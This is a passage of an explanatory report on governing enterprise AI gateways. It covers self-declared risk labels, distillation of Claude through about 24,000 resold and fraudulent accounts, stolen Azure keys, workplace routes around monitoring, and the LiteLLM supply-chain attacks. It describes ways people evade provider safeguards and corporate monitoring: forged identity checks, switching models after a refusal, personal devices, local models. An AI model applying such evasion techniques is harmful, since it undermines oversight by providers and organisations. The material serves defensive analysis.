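Both labels take little effort to write and save work when written honestly. The insurer's employees avoid 36 approvals per claim, and the developer of a simple form-copying program avoids duties meant for more dangerous systems. But the protocol assigns nobody to check annotations and sets no penalty for a false one. A customer can stop using a dishonest server only if it discovers the dishonesty. The AI Act, by contrast, lets an authority demand the developer's reasons, order changes and impose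 a fine.

A self-written field adds nothing against a dishonest party that can freely copy an honest party's answer, but a penalty makes the copying risky. Let S be the money a developer saves with a false classification, F the fine, and p the chance that an authority discovers the deception and proves it. A developer that cares only about money, and faces no other costs, gains from lying if

S > p × F.

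Suppose the false label saves the developer €500,000 and the fine would be €5 million. The fine then deters the developer only if the chance of paying it is at least 10%. That chance may be low, because authorities need a reason to investigate and may have to prove that the developer meant to evade the rules. An investigation may also come long after a gateway has started relying on the label.

An honest classification can become wrong, because it depends on the system's intended purpose. If the life insurer started using the form-copying program to rank applicants, the catalogue entry would still read "not high-risk". Under the Act, a customer that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the developer's duties. The gateway might detect the new use from the prompts, but only if someone had configured it to check for such uses.

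A company can treat the legal label much as it treats a tool's hints. It can accept a developer's statement that a system is high-risk and apply stricter rules at once. But someone at the company should compare the developer's assessment with the planned use before the company relaxes any rule based on a "not high-risk" label. Article 6(4) gives authorities, but not customers, a right to see that assessment, so the company should ask for it before signing the contract.

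## Resale accounts for Claude: when the caller's identity is hidden

When a customer runs a gateway or resells access, the provider may know only what the customer tells it about the people writing the prompts. This makes it hard to keep out people the provider has banned, or to notice misuse that shows only across many requests from one person.

### Copying Claude through 24,000 accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of secretly using Claude to improve their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000.

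Developers routinely make cheaper versions of their own models through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Anthropic forbids outsiders to copy Claude this way. Anthropic says it does so both for commercial reasons and because the copy can gain Claude's abilities without the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or attack computer systems.

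Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The three companies therefore used resale services, which hold many accounts with Anthropic and with the cloud platforms that offer Claude. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and handled unrelated customers' requests alongside those used for the copying.

A single request could look harmless. Anthropic wrote an example, resembling the real ones, of a prompt instructing Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. An insurer might send the same instructions. Anthropic could recognize the copying only when it saw tens of thousands of variations coming from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The 24,000 accounts averaged only about 700 exchanges each, so many may have looked ordinary on their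 own.

### Who could observe what

Anthropic inferred the companies' identities from network addresses, metadata, shared payment methods and the timing of requests, because it had no field that named them. It traced metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity matched the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

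| Party | What it could observe | What it could not observe directly |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Prompts, outputs, payments, network addresses and timing across all its accounts | Who was using a resold account |
| Resale service | Its own customers, and the full text of their exchanges | What customers later did with the answers |
| Cloud platform offering Claude | The accounts on its own platform | Related accounts elsewhere, unless someone told it |
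| Ordinary customer of a resale service | Its own prompts and the answers | Who else shared the account |

Several independent kinds of evidence make the attribution more convincing than a matching network address would. But Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

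### Larger campaigns, and customers who never chose Claude

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. Alibaba's and Moonshot's campaigns were larger than any described in the first account.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
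| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | No total; bought records of other people's exchanges | Not stated |
| MiniMax | No total; ran a resale service through a shell company | Not stated |

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic had attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba in a June letter to American lawmakers. That figure covered 22 April to 5 June, so it only partly overlaps with the later one. The increase could come from heavier traffic in June and July, or from accounts that Anthropic hadn't yet connected with Alibaba.

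At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A busy business application could easily make as many. Some of these accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic couldn't assume that every request from an account came from the one company it had identified.

Over ten days, Moonshot also forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts and presented the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. This model substitution had a different purpose from the resellers' frauds, because Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges as training material. If a company had approved Kimi, its gateway would have logged these requests as going to Kimi, with no sign that the company's data had gone to Anthropic.

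Anthropic had no contract with these people and no identifiers for them, but hiding their names did not protect their privacy, because their prompts revealed a great deal. One user, whom Anthropic thinks probably had links to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. An engineer working for a Chinese state-owned company exposed working passwords. DeepSeek also forwarded some of its customers' requests, including one user's credentials for a Russian government database.

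### Identifiers for the people behind an account

An honest application or gateway can show the provider which requests come from the same person by filling in an optional identifier field, which OpenAI calls "safety_identifier" and Anthropic calls "user_id". Both companies want a code instead of a name. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends a hash of the username or email address, and a session number for visitors who haven't logged in. Anthropic tells developers not to include names, email addresses or phone numbers.

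Commercial gateways can pass these codes on. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, a developer sets one value and the gateway puts it into the field each provider uses. If the gateway switches to another provider after a failure, it sends the new provider the same value. But for embeddings, which turn text into numbers for search, Vercel sends an identifier only to OpenAI's models.

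An example shows what a provider loses when all traffic arrives under one account. Suppose an honest reseller sends 10,000 requests a day, and one customer, responsible for 100 of them, is copying the model. Requests for detailed reasoning make up 80% of that customer's traffic and 20% of everyone else's. The provider would expect about 2,000 such requests from a wholly ordinary account of this size. Here it receives

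0.2 × 9,900 + 0.8 × 100 = 2,060.

Chance alone commonly moves the account's daily total by about 40, so the extra 60 requests prove little. If each request carries an identifier, the provider can see that 80 of one customer's 100 requests are of this kind. It would expect about 20, and chance would move that number by only about 4.

Identifiers also reduce the number of users affected when a provider acts. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for another seven days, OpenAI can end the whole organisation's access to the model. With identifiers, it can delay a single user's answers for extra checks before resorting to a block. OpenRouter's *User tracking* warns customers that requests without an identifier share one identity for the whole account, so a single user's violation can lead a provider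 to block everyone.

An insurer with thousands of claims handlers therefore has a good reason to fill in the field. Its gateway should set the value from the employee's sign-in, so that an application can't choose it. The insurer can keep a private list linking codes to employees and investigate when a provider reports a code. OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier, so a wrongly blocked employee would need a new code. One who misused the service could also regain access with a new code, so OpenAI asks customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

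These identifiers are useful only if the intermediary is honest. The intermediary reports them to the provider, so a resale service that wants to hide its customers can invent codes or leave the field empty. Identifiers help a provider deal with a bad user when the gateway is honest, but they can't expose a gateway that is helping that user.

### Stolen keys at Microsoft

An account can also be registered under an accurate name but used by someone else. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over misuse of its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. In February 2025, it named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of the group collected customers' credentials from public sources, used them to enter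 the accounts, and resold the access. Buyers used it to make sexual images of celebrities without the celebrities' consent.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) says that Microsoft requires people opening an account to give an accurate name, location and contact details, and allows only customers who meet its criteria to use the service. But a request needed only a valid key, a random string of 52 letters and numbers. When a thief used the key of a company in Pennsylvania, the key correctly identified the company's account but did not identify the thief.

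In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' keys to generate prohibited material. When it investigated, it found that the keys were stolen. Three people it later added to the case had also entered its systems unlawfully, but they didn't appear to have made anything that broke its rules, so a content filter probably wouldn't have flagged their requests.

Microsoft normally stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days so that it can investigate abuse. Customers with confidential data and a low risk of misuse can apply to change this monitoring, and if Microsoft lets them turn it off, it stores neither. This is reasonable for a hospital or a law firm, but if someone stole that customer's key, Microsoft would be less likely to notice and would have no text to examine afterwards.

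The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation, and members of the group began blaming one another. Microsoft's staff and lawyers had spent months on the case. Customers can reduce the risk of key theft with less work. Microsoft advises those with live applications to replace fixed keys with its sign-in system, or at least to change the keys regularly. A gateway that keeps provider keys away from callers, as PayPal's does, also leaves fewer copies to steal.

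### Identity checks and approved access

By the time of its February disclosure, Anthropic had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It can also require proof of identity when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

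These checks raise the cost of each fraudulent account, but they don't stop a determined seller. Uren reports that the resale market supplies forged documents and sometimes recruits real people to complete a check in person. Even a perfect check establishes only who opened an account, and someone else may be using it. The Microsoft case began with accounts belonging to genuine customers.

Crackdowns on resale also harm honest people. Students, professors, software developers and hobbyists buy resold access, often for 70% to 90% less than the official price. Most are not copying anything, and a successful crackdown would cut them off too. Customers whom Anthropic wrongly suspects of reselling have to hand over identity documents or lose their accounts.

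Approved-access programmes apply stricter checks only to the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI, for instance, has one for life-science organisations that need a less restricted version of its services. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen no copying attempts against Claude Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public couldn't use. This suggests that restricting access works, although a copier might have preferred models that were easier to reach. But legitimate researchers must apply and wait, and smaller organisations may find it harder to qualify. Uren argues that the export controls the American government briefly placed on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models would probably have prevented copying by Chinese companies, but only because they kept nearly everyone from using the models.

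### Sharing information between providers

Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of these campaigns with other AI companies, cloud platforms and the authorities. The September findings show why one provider's records aren't enough. Zhipu first tried to copy Claude Fable's cyber abilities, but the model's safeguards got in the way, so it turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Without a warning, the other company would have seen only new customers interested in security exercises.

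The American government promised in April 2026 to encourage sharing between providers, but Uren doubts that sharing will achieve much, because the resale market makes enough money to adapt to anything short of a ban. Sellers replace their accounts and network addresses, so shared lists go out of date. But a shared warning can still help the next provider cut off a known network sooner, even if it can't close the market. The main danger of sharing is that errors spread too. If one provider mistook an insurer's gateway for a resale service and the others believed the warning, the insurer could lose access to several providers at once.

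Sharing information about individual users would go further, but it raises a serious privacy objection. A provider that receives the same code with each of an employee's requests can link months of that person's questions, perhaps about an illness or a dispute with a manager. Using a plain hash of the employee's email address as the code helps only partly, because anyone who already has the address can compute the same hash and look for it. A gateway can prevent this by including a secret key in the calculation. Using a different key for each provider stops providers from combining their records on one employee, but it also stops them from warning each other about a dangerous user.

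Prompts may identify people whatever the gateway does with the code. The conversations that Xiaomi sent to Claude contained the names and contact details of hundreds of users. An organisation that wants to protect its employees therefore also has to remove personal details from the text, even though this may remove information an investigator would need.

### Safeguards that do not depend on a name

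Anthropic has also made copying Claude harder for callers it can't identify. It encrypts the written reasoning Claude returns, which is especially useful for training another model. Copying campaigns commonly change earlier parts of a conversation that contains this reasoning. Since 31 August 2026, new accounts using certain models get an error if they do this. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the rule covers all accounts for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, including customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The check compares the conversation with what produced the reasoning, so Anthropic doesn't have to trust anything the caller says.

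Governance layers can break this rule by accident. A gateway that shortens old messages, inserts reminders or changes the available tools midway may have to work differently. If it replaces customers' names with realistic substitutes, it must use the same substitutes throughout the conversation. Developers can drop the affected reasoning instead of receiving an error, but the model may then use many more tokens. On some models, reasoning is also lost if a gateway moves a conversation to an account that isn't linked to the original.

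In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the company's new methods had cut the amount of data that copiers collected by around 90% to 99%. This estimate can cover only the copying that Anthropic recognises. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts the classifiers' false-alarm rate below 0.1%. If that rate applied to each request, a company sending a million legitimate requests a day could have up to 1,000 blocked, and it might still have to pay for them.

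## Unapproved AI use at work: callers who never reach the layer

A resale service hides who is calling, but the provider still receives the request under some account. If a claims handler pastes a letter into a personal chatbot account, the insurer's gateway receives nothing. For such requests, the layer fails Anderson's condition that the system always invoke the monitor, however good its rules are. Security vendors call unapproved AI use at work "shadow AI", and several surveys tried to measure it in 2026.

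### What the surveys counted

The most widely reported figure comes from PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026). PagerDuty, which sells software for running IT operations, had Wakefield Research survey 1,250 non-IT office workers online in April 2026. They worked in the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia, at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Among those who had ever used AI for work, 66% had used AI tools "even though they believed they were not allowed under company policies".

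Press reports made this sound worse. Hale (2026), in *Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability*, wrote, "Two-thirds of workers use unapproved AI tools". Udinmwen (2026), in *Intentionally hide using AI*, described two-thirds of office workers as "secretly using banned AI tools". But the 66% excludes people who have never used AI for work, counts even a single occasion at any time in the past, and depends on what employees believed the policy was. Not all of the use was secret either, since 29% of those who use AI at work said they wouldn't hide it.

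Another of the survey's results is hard to believe. Of the people who had broken the rules as they understood them, 48% said they had faced formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action, which would be almost a third of everyone in the sample who uses AI for work. Fortune (2026) reports a survey in which only 21% of workers had ever been warned about AI policy, and 34% didn't know which tools their employer had approved.

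Trinity College Dublin's *AI Economy in Ireland 2026* (2026) instead asked 250 senior leaders whether their organisation allowed free or public AI tools for work, and whether employees used them. The university worked on the survey with Microsoft Ireland, which sells AI tools. Where the organisation prohibited the tools, 39% of leaders said employees used them anyway, but only about 31 organisations had such a ban.

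Omni Calculator, a website that sells no security products, surveyed 918 employed adults in the United States and distinguished bans on AI from a lack of approval. Only 5% said their employer blocked AI entirely, while 28% could use it but had no formal approval, and 64% had tools that their employer backed.

Many of the other figures come from companies that sell controls. Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026) quotes a figure from Okta, which sells identity checks, and another from the careers site Resume Now. Ricoh's *Businesses face added productivity, governance and security challenges with disconnected workplace technology* (2026) announced a survey by a seller of workplace technology, and Hale (2026), in *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever*, reported the survey's main result. Netskope and Akamai, whose figures appear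 in Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), sell products that monitor and restrict AI use. They measured what their customers' employees did instead of surveying them.

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PagerDuty | People who use AI for work and have ever done so while believing it was against policy | 66% |
| Hale, on Ricoh's survey | Workers who use unapproved tools every month | Half |
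| Human Resources Director, on Okta's research | Workers who use tools their employer hasn't approved | 52% |
| Human Resources Director, on Resume Now's survey | Workers who have used AI tools they found themselves | 76% |
| Netskope | Users of AI apps who use personal accounts | 47% |
| Akamai | Workplace AI conversations held under personal identities | 47% |

The figures differ mainly because they measure different things. The 76% includes people whose employers have no objection, and 52% of the workers in that survey said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones. The two results of 47% match by coincidence, since one is a share of people and the other a share of conversations. Akamai also found that 14.4% of conversations under a corporate email address ran on a personal subscription. Based on its figures, about 55% of conversations took place outside a company licence.

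Self-reports can be wrong because employees conceal their AI use or misunderstand the policy, while monitoring software misses personal phones. Employers' estimates may be the least informed. In a German survey by the industry association Bitkom, *Beschäftigte nutzen vermehrt Schatten-KI* (2025), 8% of companies said private AI tools were in widespread use among their staff, 17% knew of isolated cases, and another 17% suspected such use but weren't sure.

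### Why the gateway's log cannot fill the gap

Suppose the insurer's gateway logs 50,000 requests a day. If employees send another 5,000 by other routes, the gateway misses 9% of the total, and if they send another 50,000 it misses half, but the log is identical in both cases.

Looking for employees who never appear in the log doesn't reliably identify unapproved use either, because they may be using personal accounts or not using AI at all. In a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 American employees, only 28% used AI at work a few times a week or more, so a claims handler who rarely appears in the log is not necessarily using AI elsewhere.

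The insurer therefore needs evidence from outside the gateway, such as network records, scans of laptops, expense claims or an anonymous survey. For its own accounts with providers, it can more simply compare the tokens billed with the tokens the gateway recorded. If the bill shows many more, someone is probably using a company key without going through the gateway.

### Four ways around the layer

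Personal accounts are the most familiar way around the gateway, and keeping provider keys in it, as PayPal does, has no effect on them. On company laptops, a managed browser or network filter can block consumer AI sites and check which account someone has signed in with. However, Akamai's 14.4% figure shows that a company email address doesn't guarantee a company licence.

None of this covers an employee's own phone on a mobile network. Half of the people in PagerDuty's survey had used a personal device to complete work tasks with AI. The insurer can restrict claims files to managed devices, which limits what employees can copy, but they can still retype a paragraph or photograph the screen.

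AI features inside other software are harder to block. Suppose the insurer's document editor gains a button that summarises letters. The editor's vendor sends the text from its own servers to a model provider, using its own key. The insurer's network carries only ordinary traffic to an approved product, and blocking that traffic would stop people from editing documents. According to Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations*, many security programmes don't detect these features.

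Purchasing rules work better here. Before signing, the insurer can require the vendor to name its model providers, give notice of new AI features, and let administrators turn off any AI feature. Some vendors may agree to send requests through the customer's gateway. But an update can add a new feature between contract reviews, and the purchasing department may never hear about a free trial.

Some teams also hold their own provider keys, perhaps because they started a project before the gateway existed. The company can fix this for its own accounts by cancelling the old keys and issuing new ones only to the gateway. A team can still open a new account with a credit card, so the finance department has to refuse such expenses, and the company has to block its servers from contacting providers directly.

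A list of forbidden addresses is a weak way to do that. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) lists 184 entries for services through which software can reach a model, including resellers and relays. Changing one setting is usually enough to switch an agent to another service, and a new relay can use an address that nobody has listed. The insurer can instead let its servers reach only the few addresses they need. That would be impractical for most laptops, whose users need much of the web.

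An employee can use an open-weight model without sending requests to an outside provider. They download the model and run it with a free program such as Ollama, and their prompts stay on the laptop. The employer has no provider key to withhold and no purchase to refuse. A network filter can block the download, but the sites that offer models also host other material, and the file can arrive on a memory stick. Once the model is on the laptop, no network control can intercept its prompts, and no provider checks them for misuse.

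Only control of the device helps at that point. The insurer can limit laptops to approved programs, which is reasonable for claims handlers but difficult for developers, who write and run new programs every day. For developers, the insurer has to rely more on detection.

### Finding agents on company laptops

Canale and Soulis built an open-source detector for Windows that scans a laptop every hour. It combines several clues, including installed software, settings, and which program is connected to which AI service. It needs several clues because an AI agent's behaviour isn't distinctive. A program that installs software packages also connects to a remote service and runs commands.

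The researchers tested this with 12 simulated agents and with "behavioural twins", programs that acted the same way but contacted a service unrelated to AI. Two simple rules based on behaviour alone wrongly flagged every twin. The detector flagged no twins and found every agent in most of the five runs. The test used a single computer, so it shows what kinds of evidence work but can't provide reliable detection rates.

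In a separate experiment, the detector found an intermittently connected agent in about one of every three scans. If the scans were independent, eight hourly scans would find such an agent at least once about 96% of the time. Hourly scans would usually miss a script that runs once for two minutes. The detector also misses agents inside WSL 2, which runs Linux within Windows, and it recognises local models only if they use their default settings or known components.

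When the detector finds an unapproved tool, it shows the employee a notice to acknowledge instead of blocking the tool. Canale and Soulis chose this partly because they see unapproved tools as a source of useful ideas as well as risk.

### Does strictness backfire?

Many people who work on this problem are also reluctant to block unapproved AI use. Harish Peri, who runs AI security at Okta, says that outright bans push AI use further out of view. Keith Kirkpatrick, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told Fortune that employers shouldn't penalise unapproved use, because it reveals what the approved tools lack. PagerDuty's survey gives his point some support, since 44% of respondents had used AI to work around limitations in approved tools.

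People can also have strong reasons to ignore a ban. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, eight participants worked at companies that did not allow generative AI, and some admitted using it secretly. Participants said the productivity gain mattered especially to them because of their disability.

The opposing argument is that a gateway is not a safety control if employees can choose not to use it. An employee who wants help with fraud has more reason than anyone to avoid it. Netskope criticises companies that trust users instead of relying on technical enforcement, and reports that half of organisations have no enforceable data-protection rules for AI apps.

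Both arguments fit into one formula. If r is the share of harmful requests that go through the gateway and d is the share of those that it detects, then

share of all harmful requests detected = r × d.

Suppose every harmful request goes through the gateway, which detects 40% of them. A stricter filter would detect 60% of the harmful requests it receives, but if it drove more than a third of them elsewhere, the company would detect fewer than before. Those who favour an easy approved route worry that the share of harmful requests going through the gateway will fall. Their opponents reply that the company never controlled that share while the route was voluntary.

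Netskope has the best before-and-after data. During 2025, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share with company accounts rose from 25% to 62%. The share using both rose from 4% to 9%. The number of AI users in the average organisation tripled over the same period. The table applies these averages to an organisation that began with 100 AI users.

| Accounts used | Start of the year | End of the year |
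|---|---|---|
| Personal only | 74 | 114 |
| Both | 4 | 27 |
| Company only | 21 | 159 |

The share of people using personal accounts fell sharply, but the number rose from 78 to 141, so a company that tracked only the share would think the problem had shrunk.

The figures still support offering an approved route. At the end of the year, only about 15% of people with a company account also used a personal one. MSP Channel's *Always-on AI puts European data governance under pressure* reports a similar share, about 21%, from Netskope's European data. Some of the others might never have wanted a personal account, and some may have used one on a phone, where Netskope couldn't see it. Companies also tightened their controls during the year, so the data can't separate the effect of better tools from that of stricter rules.

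Netskope argues that blocking works too. The number of AI apps it tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, but the number in use at the average organisation rose only from 6 to 8. This is weak evidence, because most new apps attract few users anyway. In Akamai's data, fewer than 5% of an organisation's people used any app outside its ten most popular. An employee who switched from a blocked site to a phone would also disappear from Netskope's data, as if they had stopped using AI.

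The Irish survey suggests that bans may reduce use without ending it. Leaders reported use of public tools at 93% of the organisations that allowed them and 39% of those that did not. But organisations where few people want AI may be more willing to ban it, and leaders are unlikely to know about use that employees conceal.

Two studies that appear to show bans failing do not settle the question for a company. Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, conclude from a mathematical model that prohibition leaves risk close to where it started. The model measures the gap in a company's protection as

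gap = starting gap × (1 − 0.9 × share of seven types of technical control in use).

It defines prohibition as a written ban with no technical controls. The share is then zero and the gap can't change, so the conclusion follows from the definition. That conclusion doesn't apply to a ban that a company enforces on its devices and network.

*Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) compared scientific papers from countries with and without legal access to ChatGPT. Scientists generally used it more in the countries without legal access, where services offering workarounds had quickly appeared. A block on a whole country is much easier to evade than one on a managed laptop, but an employee can get around the laptop block by using a phone.

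An insurer can reasonably give claims handlers a good approved tool first and then block the alternatives on company devices. That should bring most ordinary work into the gateway, but it won't stop someone who is determined to avoid it. For the most dangerous uses, the insurer can control access to its own systems. If the claims database and the payment system accept only credentials that the gateway holds, an agent outside the gateway can't read a claim or send money directly, whichever model it runs on, though an employee can still ask a personal chatbot how to forge an invoice.

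## The LiteLLM compromises: when the layer itself fails

If an insurer's claims database and payment system accept only credentials that the gateway holds, anyone who takes over the gateway can use those credentials. PayPal's engineers list this concentration of risk first among Cosmos's limitations. In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that many teams run on their own machines to reach OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that such a gateway holds the most valuable keys in a company's AI systems.

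### March: a scanner that could read the publishing credentials

On 24 March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM in quick succession to PyPI, the public index where Python programmers get much of their software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The malware searched machines for secrets such as cloud credentials and database passwords, then sent them to an address that imitated LiteLLM's own.

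Customers who ran the official container image (a bundle of the gateway and the components it needs) were not affected, because the image used fixed versions of its components. The people at risk had installed LiteLLM from PyPI without specifying a version. Some had never chosen LiteLLM, because other AI software can install it automatically. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* reports that users discovered the attack because a bug in the malware endlessly started new processes and crashed their machines. Without the bug, the attackers might have had longer than 40 minutes.

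In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) traced the attack to LiteLLM's build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and publishes each version. The pipeline ran Trivy, a tool that looks for security flaws, without specifying a version, and attackers had compromised Trivy. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, so the malicious copy of Trivy could read the long-lived credentials for publishing releases that were stored there. The attackers used those credentials to upload packages straight to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's source code. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also attributes the attack to a token exposed through Trivy.

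LiteLLM then replaced its credentials and began scanning and publishing in separate environments and pinning the versions of its pipeline tools. It also started switching to short-lived publishing credentials and signing its container images. By October, an authorised engineer normally had to start each release, and a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office had to approve it.

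### October: the official pipeline publishes malware

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the second attack to May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to a tool it used for running AI agents. Staff quickly removed the file and identified which exposed keys to cancel, but nobody cancelled the master key.

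On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool. LiteLLM had built the tool to experiment with letting agents propose code changes, so the tool held a token for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The agents needed only limited access, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried the owner's powers. GitHub can ask owners for a second proof of identity before sensitive changes, but not for changes made with this type of token.

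The attacker used the owner's access to steal tokens belonging to two engineers, then tried to make the release system package code from a malicious repository. That change needed an approval the attacker couldn't get, so they used the owner's token to turn off the restriction. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had also relaxed the rule about the office device to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started one with a stolen token and approved it with another.

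The malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00 and had the PyPI packages frozen by 13:23. The container images stayed up until about 14:20 because staff first had to wake the people who could remove them. This time, using the official image did not protect customers. Cornelißen reports that several labels that customers use to fetch a current image, including "latest", pointed to malicious images.

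The malware stole the provider keys in the gateway's database, along with cloud credentials and passwords saved in browsers. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) analysed it for Microsoft in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* and found that it abused a feature that runs code whenever Python starts. The malware was therefore active even when someone ran a Python program unrelated to LiteLLM.

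The security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The number of affected organisations could be much smaller, because an automated build system may download the same package many times a day. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the credentials gave access to. Criminals use such access to run models at the victim's expense. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

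A thief with a provider's credential can send requests directly to the provider, so the victim's gateway would not log them. The gateway's other records also become doubtful, because it can establish who made a request only while it runs the code its owner intended, and malware on the same machine could change the log. An insurer investigating such an attack would need records from elsewhere, such as its providers' bills.

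### Why the March measures were not enough

The changes after March mainly protected the pipeline from a malicious tool running inside it. They also made the October attack harder, because the attacker couldn't get the change approved and had to take a more conspicuous route. But the organisation's owner could turn off those restrictions, and the attacker had held the owner's token for 11 days. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have removed the office-device rule too, even if LiteLLM had left it in place.

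The relaxed approval rule was also weaker than it looked. It was supposed to require two people, but GitHub could check only that the request and approval came from two accounts, so one attacker with two stolen tokens was enough to satisfy it. Any gateway that requires a second administrator to approve rule changes has the same weakness if one thief can steal both administrators' logins.

In both attacks, a tool with a minor job had access to a credential that could publish a release. LiteLLM had started to fix this in its pipeline after March, but the agent tool was a separate system and still had the owner's token.

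### What a valid signature proved

LiteLLM's pipeline signed container images by using a secret key to compute a code from each image's contents. Customers could check the code with a matching public key, and the check would fail if anyone had changed the image after signing. A successful check therefore proved that someone with access to the secret key had signed exactly that image.

Dholakia and Jaff wanted signatures to protect customers even if attackers stole the publishing credentials. Signatures can do this in an attack like the one in March, which bypassed the pipeline, as long as the attackers don't also get the signing key. In October, however, the pipeline itself built and signed the malicious version. A customer who checked the signature could confirm that the image came from LiteLLM's pipeline, but not that the pipeline had packaged the code LiteLLM's engineers had reviewed.

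Comparing a release with the public source code is better evidence on that point. LiteLLM did this after the March attack for releases back to version 1.78.0. The same check would probably have exposed the October release, because its code came from a different repository. An attacker with the owner's token could also have put the malware in the public repository, but then anyone reading the code could have noticed it.

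LiteLLM replaced its signing key two days after the October attack. In November, it switched to "keyless" signing, which leaves no stored key to steal. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the December instructions for checking a release, and the check depends on which automated workflow made the release. That workflow is in LiteLLM's release repository, so an attacker who could change the repository, as in October, could still produce a malicious release that passed the check.

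Other changes addressed the cause more directly. During the investigation, LiteLLM removed every account from its GitHub organisation except one it was confident the attacker had not affected. It also began revoking every token for its internal systems and outside suppliers. The security firm Trail of Bits has since reviewed the code, and LiteLLM is releasing fixes for the flaws the firm found.

### How quickly to install updates

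LiteLLM's customers could have avoided both attacks by waiting a day before installing new versions. Suppose an insurer's servers installed the newest PyPI version once a day at a random time. The malicious packages were available for about 40 minutes in March and 104 minutes in October, so the chances of installing one would have been

40 ÷ 1,440 = 2.8% and 104 ÷ 1,440 = 7.2%.

A one-day delay would have reduced both chances to zero, because the packages were gone by then. This protection depends on other people installing the new version first and noticing the problem, so it would weaken if everyone waited.

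Waiting also leaves known flaws open for longer. In versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 of LiteLLM, the code that checks callers' keys had a serious flaw, which LiteLLM fixed in 2026. Customers who delay installing such a fix are still exposed after it becomes public, and Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry*, warn that attackers with AI agents can use a public fix as a blueprint for exploiting the flaw. LiteLLM now distributes the most severe fixes privately before it publishes them. This helps customers with early access, but everyone else has to wait, and an attacker who obtains a private fix could use it against those still waiting.

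An insurer could delay routine updates by a few days and install urgent security fixes as soon as someone has compared them with the source code. Letting the gateway's servers connect only to the addresses they need would help here too. In both attacks the malware sent stolen data to an address that resembled LiteLLM's, so this rule would probably have blocked the theft on those servers, though not on developers' laptops.

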